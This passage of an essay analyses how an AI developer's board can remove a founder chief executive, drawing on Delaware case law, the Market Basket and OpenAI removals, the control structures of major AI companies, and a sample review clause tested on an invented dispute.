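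Speed and fairness conflict most when the chief executive is popular, because each day the board spends hearing his side gives his supporters another day to organise. Suspension is a reasonable compromise because it limits what he can do while leaving the board free to conclude that he did nothing wrong. But a public suspension damages him even if he is innocent, so the board needs a plan for reinstating him as well as one for replacing him.

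Directors in a hurry can persuade themselves that almost anything is an emergency, so they should write down why they are skipping a step and when they will complete it. For example, if they suspend the chief executive before holding a hearing, they can hold it the following week.

### Must the board warn him?

A chief executive who controls most of the votes could replace the directors if he learned in time that they planned to dismiss him. Delaware judges have disagreed for decades about whether the directors have to give him that chance.

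The older cases protected a director's chance to join the discussion. In 1915 the Court of Chancery held that a special meeting is unlawful unless every director receives due notice, because an absent director might have changed the others' minds. In 1972 the court invalidated a meeting that one director had missed because the chairman told him it would be postponed. In 1983 the court upheld a decision made at a surprise meeting because the director who objected was there, knew the subject and could have stayed to argue.

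In *Koch v. Stearn* (1992), Stearn was the chief executive of a struggling company and held most of its votes. Koch, an outside director, offered to invest $2 million if Stearn resigned. Another director called a meeting about the company's "dire financial condition" and sent draft resolutions, including one to remove Stearn, to everyone except him. The court held that this was trickery and invalidated the removal. It reasoned that if Stearn had seen the drafts, he could have replaced one of the directors before the vote. Delaware's Supreme Court vacated the ruling because Stearn resigned during the appeal, but other judges continued to rely on it.

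In *VGS v. Castiel* (2000), two of the three managers of a limited liability company signed a merger that took control away from Castiel, who held 75% of the votes. The company's agreement let two managers act in writing without telling the third. The court held that they should have warned him anyway, even though he would have used the warning to stop them.

In *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002), the founder and chief executive, Adlerstein, held more than 70% of the votes in a company that couldn't pay its staff. An investor would rescue it only if Adlerstein resigned. The other two directors arranged the deal without telling him, then approved it and dismissed him at a meeting he attended. The judge accepted that they had acted in good faith, but held that Adlerstein had a right to a warning because he was both a director and a stockholder, though neither role alone would have given him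 that right.

Fogel, the U.S. Energy chief executive whose directors dismissed him without a proper meeting, didn't control the company. The judge in his case said in 2007 that the directors should still have warned him, because he could have called a meeting of stockholders and asked them to intervene.

The other directors spent three months planning Klaassen's removal in private, then dismissed him at a regular meeting. He challenged the dismissal and lost. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that deception makes a board's decision voidable, meaning that a court may cancel it, but not automatically void. Someone who goes along with a voidable decision can lose the right to challenge it, as Klaassen did by joining board committees and helping his successor settle in.

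In the Market Basket case, Laster wrote that *Koch*, *VGS*, *Adlerstein* and *Fogel* were wrongly decided if they require a board to give a director extra warning so that he can defeat its plans. Directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders as a whole, not to whoever has the most votes. Delaware's statute puts the board in charge, and a duty to warn would let a chief executive keep his job against the judgment of an independent majority. He thought that under *Fogel*'s reasoning, a board could not dismiss a chairman and chief executive who could call a stockholders' meeting until it had given him time to call one, however few shares he owned.

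Laster also found the reasoning in *Adlerstein* illogical. He could not see how being both a director and a stockholder gives someone a right to this warning if neither role does on its own.

The judge kept the rule against deception. ArentFox Schiff's *No Advance Notice Required*, a law firm's note, explains that under his ruling a court can cancel a decision if a false statement induced a director to attend the meeting. Misstating the purpose of an emergency meeting would count as deception, but raising the chief executive's performance at a general meeting with no set agenda would not, even if the directors meant to surprise him. Directors may also talk among themselves beforehand, as long as they tell the full board anything important and leave room for real discussion.

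A judge of the Court of Chancery can decline to follow his colleagues but can't overrule them, so ArentFox Schiff is also wrong to write that Laster overruled the earlier cases. The Supreme Court affirmed *VGS* in 2001. In a 2016 case it declined to say whether any of the four was right, and Chief Justice Leo Strine criticised board factions that develop "Pearl Harbor-like plans." Demoulas was neither a director nor a majority stockholder, so Laster didn't need to settle what a board owes someone who is both, and another judge could still follow *Adlerstein*.

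An AI developer's board that wants to remove a founder who holds most of the shareholder votes should act at a regular meeting if it can, and should never lie about the purpose of a special meeting. Even if the vote is valid, the founder may be able to replace the directors the next day, so winning a dispute over notice would gain them very little.

### Making the removal hold

After a failed removal, a company may also lose staff who would have challenged its chief executive. Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had left OpenAI by May 2024, including some the company had reportedly fired. They may have left for reasons other than the failed removal. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team, said OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and his team had struggled to get enough computing power.

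The board needs a successor who has agreed to take the job and understands why it is vacant. OpenAI's directors first appointed Mira Murati, but she wanted Altman back, which they should have found out before the vote. At Allegro, Hood was already a director and became chief executive at the meeting that removed Klaassen. In January 2025 Hachigian asked Stephen Bebis, a friend of one of Demoulas's sisters, whether he would serve as interim chief executive if necessary. The job eventually went to the finance chief, whom the staff already knew.

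An AI developer's directors should ask a candidate to replace the chief executive whether she would stay if half the researchers threatened to leave, and what she would do about the disputed model. If she would release it anyway, removing the chief executive may achieve nothing.

They also need to prepare their reasons before the announcement. In a useful statement, the board gives two or three examples that it can prove without exposing its sources, and says what will change. Market Basket's directors drafted letters and press statements with lawyers and three public relations firms before the suspension, but they still made mistakes. Michael Keyes, one of the directors, told the Boston Herald that Demoulas had reportedly said he would rather "burn it all down" than not be in charge. At trial, Keyes admitted that he didn't know who had told him this.

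Telling people early gives them time to prepare, but also time to leak the plan or organise against it. A reasonable order is to tell the successor first, then the largest investors and the company's cloud provider a few hours before the announcement, and the heads of the research teams just before everyone else. The directors need to know whether the provider will keep supplying computing power and whether an investor plans to hire the departing chief executive and his staff, but they aren't asking for permission.

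Employees will want to know what happens to their jobs and shares. OpenAI's staff had a large share sale coming when the board dismissed Altman. If the directors had got the buyers to commit to going ahead without him, some employees might have had less reason to sign the letter demanding his return.

### Three removals compared

| | Market Basket, 2014 | OpenAI, 2023 | Market Basket, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
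| Warning given | Requests for information and meetings, which he refused | None of the dismissal | A written list nine months before his suspension |
| Investigation | None that Laster describes | None before the dismissal; a law firm's review afterwards | A law firm interviewed 24 current and former employees during the suspension |
| Successor | Two outsiders as joint chief executives | Murati, then Emmett Shear two days later | The finance chief, as interim chief executive |
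| Staff reaction | A six-week walkout, with a customer boycott | Nearly all threatened to leave | A campaign on his behalf, but no repeat of the 2014 walkout |
| Outcome | He returned and bought out his opponents with his sisters | He returned within days | A court upheld the removal, and he did not appeal |

The best-prepared removal was the only one that lasted, but three cases can't prove that preparation made the difference. In 2025, Market Basket's directors had the support of sisters who owned 60% of the company. The cousins behind the 2014 removal also had a majority, but they were willing to sell, and Demoulas's branch of the family could borrow the money to buy them out. OpenAI's nonprofit had no owners to support its board, and Microsoft had offered jobs to OpenAI's employees.

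Two of the cases also involve the same man, Demoulas, and the same company. By 2025 the directors knew how he had fought his first removal and could plan for a similar fight. A board facing its first such crisis would not have that advantage, however carefully it followed the same steps.

These removals are well known because the chief executives fought back in public. Boards may often replace a chief executive suddenly, with little preparation, and without anyone outside the company hearing about a dispute. Klaassen's removal came as a surprise, and it stood even though he controlled most of the votes. None of these boards removed a chief executive to stop the release of a dangerous model, so these cases also don't show how often doing so would make anyone safer.

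## Writing the threshold into an AI developer's rules

By the time the directors of Market Basket and OpenAI had to decide what justified removing a chief executive, their disputes had begun and most people involved had taken sides. An AI developer's board can settle much of this earlier by writing down what conduct starts a review, who may suspend the chief executive and how many votes a removal takes. But the rule will fail if the chief executive can replace the directors who apply it.

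### Who can remove the chief executive now

In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who can say no when an AI company's commercial interests conflict with its mission. The table gives the position at five developers in late 2026. References to a board majority assume the usual rule that a majority of the directors at a valid meeting can act.

| Developer | Who elects the directors | Votes needed to remove the chief executive | Founders' voting share | Safety committee that can stop a release |
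|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | A majority of the company's board | None in board elections | Yes, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | A trust elects most; stockholders elect the rest | A majority of the board | 50.1% for seven co-founders together, except in the trust's elections | It has a safety and risk committee; a veto over releases is not established |
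| Meta | Stockholders | A majority of the board | About 60% for Mark Zuckerberg | None publicly established |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Stockholders, with ten votes for each insider share | A vote of the insider shares | Enough for Elon Musk to block his own removal | None publicly established |
| Google DeepMind | Stockholders of Alphabet, its parent | None for DeepMind's head, whom Alphabet's managers can replace; a board majority for Alphabet's chief executive | Just over half for Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | Internal councils of staff, with no publicly established board veto |

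### OpenAI

OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation. The Foundation alone elects the corporation's directors, through special voting rights, and can remove them. It therefore does not need a majority of the shares, and it owned only about 26% of the company after the restructuring of October 2025.

The company's directors can dismiss Sam Altman, and if they refuse, the Foundation can replace them. In practice, the two boards overlap heavily. When the restructuring took effect, Altman and every other Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. Under the terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, did not sit on both boards. Two independent directors are useful, but they can't outvote the others.

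The Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, belongs to the Foundation. The terms let the committee demand safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk limits would allow the release. Kolter may attend the company's board meetings and see the directors' papers. It is less clear whether the committee could make the company switch off a model that only its own staff use.

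The committee can't dismiss Altman, and that has an advantage. Its members can stop a model without first winning a fight over his job.

California's attorney general agreed to similar terms with OpenAI, and both officials are entitled to notice of major changes to its governance. A board that wanted to weaken the committee would therefore have to tell two officials who can sue. But an attorney general who isn't at the meeting will learn of an ignored safety warning only if someone reports it.

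### Anthropic

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, pricing 980 million of them at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). The buyers got very little control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) noted that the company had created five classes of stock and put only one on sale.

Two of the other classes determine who sits on the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds stock that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. A company owned by seven co-founders holds a second special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. *Anthropic's IPO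 reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the founders' share keeps that percentage however much ordinary stock Anthropic issues.

Anthropic set up the trust because it thought the public benefit form did not make directors accountable enough to the public.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has said that a governance body could fire him at any time, according to the headline of IT之家's *AI巨头CEO自曝：公司治理机构可随时解雇我* (2026), a report of a Bloomberg interview in June. NDTV Profit pointed out in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* that the trust can't do so directly. The trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected or replace them.

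The board had seven seats before the share sale, and the trust elected four of the directors. If everyone attends, dismissing Amodei takes four votes. He and his sister Daniela, who chairs the board, would presumably vote no, and the founders' votes now decide who fills the third seat outside the trust's control. All four of the trust's directors might therefore have to agree to dismiss him.

A vacant board seat could also keep Amodei in office. The trust elects a majority of the *authorised* seats, which may outnumber the directors in office. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported in early October that one of the trust's four seats was vacant. With six directors, a three-three vote would not remove him. The charter then in force also let the chief executive break ties, so an evenly split board could not stop him from pushing through a disputed release either. The trustees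 could prevent this by filling the seat.

Any four of the seven founders can control the special share's votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Popular AI adds that if they can't form a majority, those votes generally follow the ordinary stockholders' votes. NDTV's opinion piece *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* predicts that the founders will keep siding with Amodei, partly because each has a stake worth about $20 billion. That is a guess, but the two Amodeis need only two of the other five founders to form a majority.

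### Changing Anthropic's trust

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. According to Anthropic's post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), most changes to the trust then needed the trustees' agreement. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make changes without it, and the required majority rose as the trust gained more board seats. The trustees would also get advance notice of certain important board decisions.

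Outsiders can't easily check how stockholders could override the trust. In the pre-sale charter, loops found nothing that let them do so, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), calls the investors' power a "kill switch".

The share sale may have added another way to overrule the trust. Employees other than the co-founders receive stock that votes only on limited matters, and Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan to use that stock to break ties on some issues. After reading the filing closely, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, directors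 installed by the trustees could dismiss Amodei, but the dismissal might not last if his co-founders and most of the staff opposed it.

The founders' majority lasts only while at least three of them keep a minimum number of shares, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO*. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but he thinks it looks like a body for good governance in general, with no special focus on AI safety. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then become staggered, with only some directors facing election each year. A hostile investor would therefore need longer to replace the directors.

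### Where founder control defeats a threshold

At SpaceX, the board could not remove Musk without his consent, even under a written threshold. The company absorbed xAI in 2026, and under a draft of its share-sale filing, only holders of its ten-vote shares can remove him as chief executive or chair. Wang and Binnie (2026), in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, quote the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk, who calls this uncommon because boards usually keep that power.

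Shares with ten votes each let a founder control a company with a small stake. If he owns all of them and everyone else's shares have one vote each, he needs just over one-eleventh of the company, about 9.1%, to outvote all the other shareholders combined.

CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* describes a nine-member board at SpaceX. Suppose the directors adopted a rule that any chief executive who defies a safety stop loses his job. If Musk defied one and the other eight directors all voted against him, he would still be chief executive and could then use his votes to replace them. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company as a Texas corporation, so Delaware's limits on stockholder vetoes don't bind it. CNA also reports provisions that force some disputes into arbitration, where a stockholder's complaint would attract less attention.

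Meta's directors can dismiss Zuckerberg, but he can use his votes to replace them, and the new directors can reappoint him. At best, the threshold would remove him for a short time. That might be worthwhile if the directors used the time to secure a dangerous model, but they would lose their seats.

Google DeepMind's position is different because it is a division of a larger company. Its founders spent years negotiating for more legal independence, and Google ended the talks in 2021. Demis Hassabis, who runs it, answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who can dismiss him for being too careful as well as for being reckless.

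Page and Brin control Alphabet's votes, but neither is its chief executive, so they could support a threshold and protect the directors who enforced it. A threshold fails when the controlling founder is the chief executive or is determined to protect the chief executive.

### Three ways to write the rule

A board could keep full discretion by not writing down a threshold. It could then act immediately if it had the votes, and the chief executive would have no list of forbidden acts to work around. But this would discourage candour, because he couldn't tell which bad news might get him removed. A court would probably uphold the removal under the business judgment rule. Employees would be harder to persuade, since they would first hear the standard when the board applied it.

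A list of triggers lets everyone know the standard in advance. But if a chief executive automatically loses his job for releasing a model above a certain risk limit, he has a strong reason to make sure that the measured risk comes out just below the limit. If he crosses it, he will sue over what "release" means. Automatic dismissal may also be invalid in Delaware if it forces directors to act against their duties, which was one of Noble's objections to Gorman's bylaw.

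A founder might propose a different list, in which the triggers are the *only* grounds for removal. Directors should be very wary of this, because it would protect a chief executive who is honest and obeys every order but whom the board repeatedly has to overrule on catastrophic dangers.

The third design is a duty to review. When a trigger occurs, the directors must investigate, hear the chief executive and vote, but they remain free to keep him. This takes longer than removing him under full discretion, so the board needs the power to suspend him during the review. He can still game the triggers, but he gains less by doing so because the directors can also act without a trigger. He can report bad news more safely if the rule states that an honest report of a failed test is never a trigger.

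A duty to review creates a litigation risk for directors. Stockholders who accuse a board of ignoring warnings usually have to show that the warnings were unmistakable, which is much easier if the board defined the warnings itself, received one and did nothing. Some directors will want vague triggers for this reason. This design is still the best of the three for an AI developer, because it makes inaction difficult without deciding the outcome in advance.

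### A sample clause

This draft is for a Delaware company in which someone other than the chief executive elects most of the directors.

> The board appoints a review committee of at least three independent directors and gives it the board's full power to suspend or remove the chief executive. No member may work for the company, belong to the chief executive's family or have a stake in a competitor. The committee must open a review within 24 hours of receiving credible evidence of a trigger, which means that the chief executive has knowingly (a) continued work that the board or its safety committee ordered to stop, or let others continue it; (b) given directors false or misleadingly incomplete information that matters to a safety decision; or (c) released a model above the board's risk limit, or without the tests needed to apply that limit. "Release" means giving access to anyone outside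 the testing team, including other staff, partners and trial customers. Reporting a bad test result or arguing against a safety decision is not a trigger. On credible evidence of a trigger, a majority of the committee's members may suspend the chief executive with pay for up to 30 days, and they must name an acting chief executive at the same time. The committee hires its own lawyer and technical adviser, shows the chief executive the evidence and hears the chief executive's answer. Within 30 days of opening the review, it decides whether a trigger more likely than not occurred, votes on removal and gives the board written reasons. Removal needs a majority of the committee's members. The board may also remove the chief executive without a trigger, and a mistake in following this clause does not by itself invalidate a removal. Nobody may change this clause, or replace a committee member during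 a review, without the consent of the body that elects most of the directors.

The clause has two standards of evidence because suspension and removal do different amounts of damage. Credible evidence means a specific account from someone in a position to know, or a document. "More likely than not" is also the standard that American bank regulators must meet to remove an officer.

Directors normally have one vote each, including the chief executive and any relative on the board. A committee that leaves them out can decide on removal without their votes. Delaware lets a board delegate most of its powers to a committee, as Market Basket's board did when it suspended Arthur T. Demoulas.

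The rule deliberately requires only a simple majority. On a committee of three, a two-thirds rule would also require two votes, but a three-quarters rule would require all three, giving a veto to any member loyal to the chief executive.

Paragraph 9 belongs in the company's charter. If it is only in the bylaws, stockholders with a majority can repeal it, and often the board can too.

### An invented dispute

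An AI developer has a new model that is good at finding weaknesses in power grids. The board requires that testers with no special training succeed in fewer than 5% of their attacks on a simulated grid. The chief executive reports a result of 4%. The safety committee orders him to keep the model inside the testing team until an outside evaluator has finished.

On Wednesday he gives forty electricity companies access and calls it a "defence preview". A tester tells a director about it that evening. She adds that the company ran the grid test five times and that the 4% was the lowest result.

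The review committee meets on Thursday morning. The access records show that forty customers are using the model, which is credible evidence of a trigger. Two of the three members vote to suspend the chief executive. They appoint the head of engineering in his place, and she ends the customers' access by lunchtime.

The chief executive argues that a preview is not a release, and that the electricity companies needed time to defend themselves before criminals got a similar model from someone else. He also says he left out four of the tests because an engineer had told him their settings were wrong.

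The definition in paragraph 3 rules out the first argument. The second is a serious reason for giving the companies access, but the chief executive could have taken it to the safety committee on Tuesday. On the third, the technical adviser finds that only one of the four omitted tests had the wrong settings. The four sound tests produced 24 successes in 400 attempts, or 6%, so the model was over the limit. However, emails show that the engineer didn't correct his mistake until a day after the chief executive had reported to the board, and that the chief executive never opened the message.

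The committee finds that he knowingly defied the order to stop, but that he probably did not knowingly mislead the board and did not knowingly exceed the risk limit. Two members vote to remove him because the danger was serious and his explanation does not excuse going behind the committee's back. The third would have given him a written warning, because he had a decent motive and nobody was hurt. Under the clause, either outcome would have been legitimate.

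### How he could have evaded it

The chief executive could have persuaded the directors not to give an order. If they had only told him on Monday that they were "uncomfortable", he would have had no order to defy. Safety committees need to vote on their instructions and put them in writing.

The chief executive could also have let a deputy arrange the preview and avoided hearing about it. The clause covers letting others continue the work only if he knows they are doing so. A board can reduce this problem by requiring him to certify in writing each week that he has checked who has access to the model, so that he must either check or make a false statement.

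Repeated testing is a subtler method. If the true success rate is 6%, the model should fail, but a test with 100 attempts still has about a 28% chance of producing four or fewer successes and passing. If the company runs five such tests, the chance that at least one passes is about 80%. Combining all 500 attempts reduces the chance of a pass to about 15%. The board should therefore require every result, decide beforehand how to combine them, and let the outside evaluator choose which tests to discard.

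The risk limit may be the easiest thing to change. A chief executive who expects an evaluation to find a 6% risk can recommend raising the limit to 8% a month beforehand, and directors who rely on his technical advice may agree. Directors should ask the evaluator about any proposal to raise a limit, and be suspicious of one made shortly before a release.

If the same chief executive held 51% of the votes, the details of the clause would not constrain him. In many Delaware companies, a majority stockholder can act by written consent, without a meeting. On Thursday afternoon, he could sign a consent removing the two directors who had suspended him. Paragraph 9 would not help, because he would be the body that elects most of the directors.

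### Support from outside the company

A committee can't open a review if nobody tells it what happened. California's SB 53 helps by protecting employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A large developer must give them an anonymous way to report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. It must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer doesn't have to share it with that person.

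The tester in the invented dispute would probably qualify. But a quarterly summary would be too slow for a preview that started on Wednesday, so the review committee needs its own channel. The protection covers reports to certain government authorities and to people inside the company with authority over the problem, but it does not list outside researchers. An employee who took the same warning to an evaluator such as METR would have to rely on another law or the company's permission.

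Illinois SB 315 provides for independent audits of large AI developers. An auditor working from the original records could notice that a company ran five tests and reported only one. Audits are better for finding habits like this than for stopping a particular release, because auditors normally review what has already happened.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could make that committee the one in the sample clause and have the auditor report to it directly. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. At SpaceX, the committee might be unable to remove Musk even if it learned exactly what he had done.

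Law professors Fan and Nguyen go further and propose amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. This would stop a company from abolishing the committee when it became inconvenient, but it would not make its members independent of a founder who elects them. Lawmakers would also have to decide who appoints the members and what they may block.

### Staff and investors united against the board

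Someone could object that drafting these rules is pointless because a board depends on employees who can leave and investors who can withhold money. If both groups want the chief executive back, the directors will have to give in regardless of the rules. Fortune (2026) cites OpenAI's reversal in 2023 as an example.

Fried and Reiter object that boards should not be able to resist everyone. They compare AI companies' mission guardians with the independent board that Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, kept after Unilever bought it in 2000. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied territories. Seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever, according to Fortune. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling in the territories. In Fried and Reiter's view, the independent board hurt investors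 and achieved the opposite of what it wanted.

The comparison with a boycott is useful, but Unilever could bypass the guardians by selling the business to someone else. If a safety committee blocks a dangerous model and controls the files, an angry investor can't get it released by moving his money. Researchers who leave might build something similar elsewhere, but that takes time and computing power. The board may lose the fight over the chief executive and still have delayed the release long enough to fix a fault.

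Staff and investors are also not always united. Employees who know the rule, and can see that the chief executive broke it, may react differently from employees who receive only one vague sentence of explanation. There is no good evidence yet on how much difference this makes, because no AI developer is known to have removed a chief executive under a published threshold. A rule also won't persuade people who think the safety stop was foolish.

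Anthropic's share sale has opposing effects on the pressure to reinstate a dismissed chief executive. Its public investors can sell their stock but can't outvote the founders or choose the trust's directors, so they have less formal power to bring Amodei back than Microsoft had in practice through its offer of jobs. But employees could watch the value of their shares fall within minutes of a dismissal.

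Sometimes the staff will be right. If the researchers have seen the evidence and nearly all of them think the directors have misread it, the committee should treat that as a reason to check its findings again. It should give much less weight to a petition from people who haven't seen the evidence. The committee can tell informed objections from uninformed ones if it uses the 30-day suspension in the sample clause to show the senior researchers as much of the evidence as it can without exposing the person who came forward.
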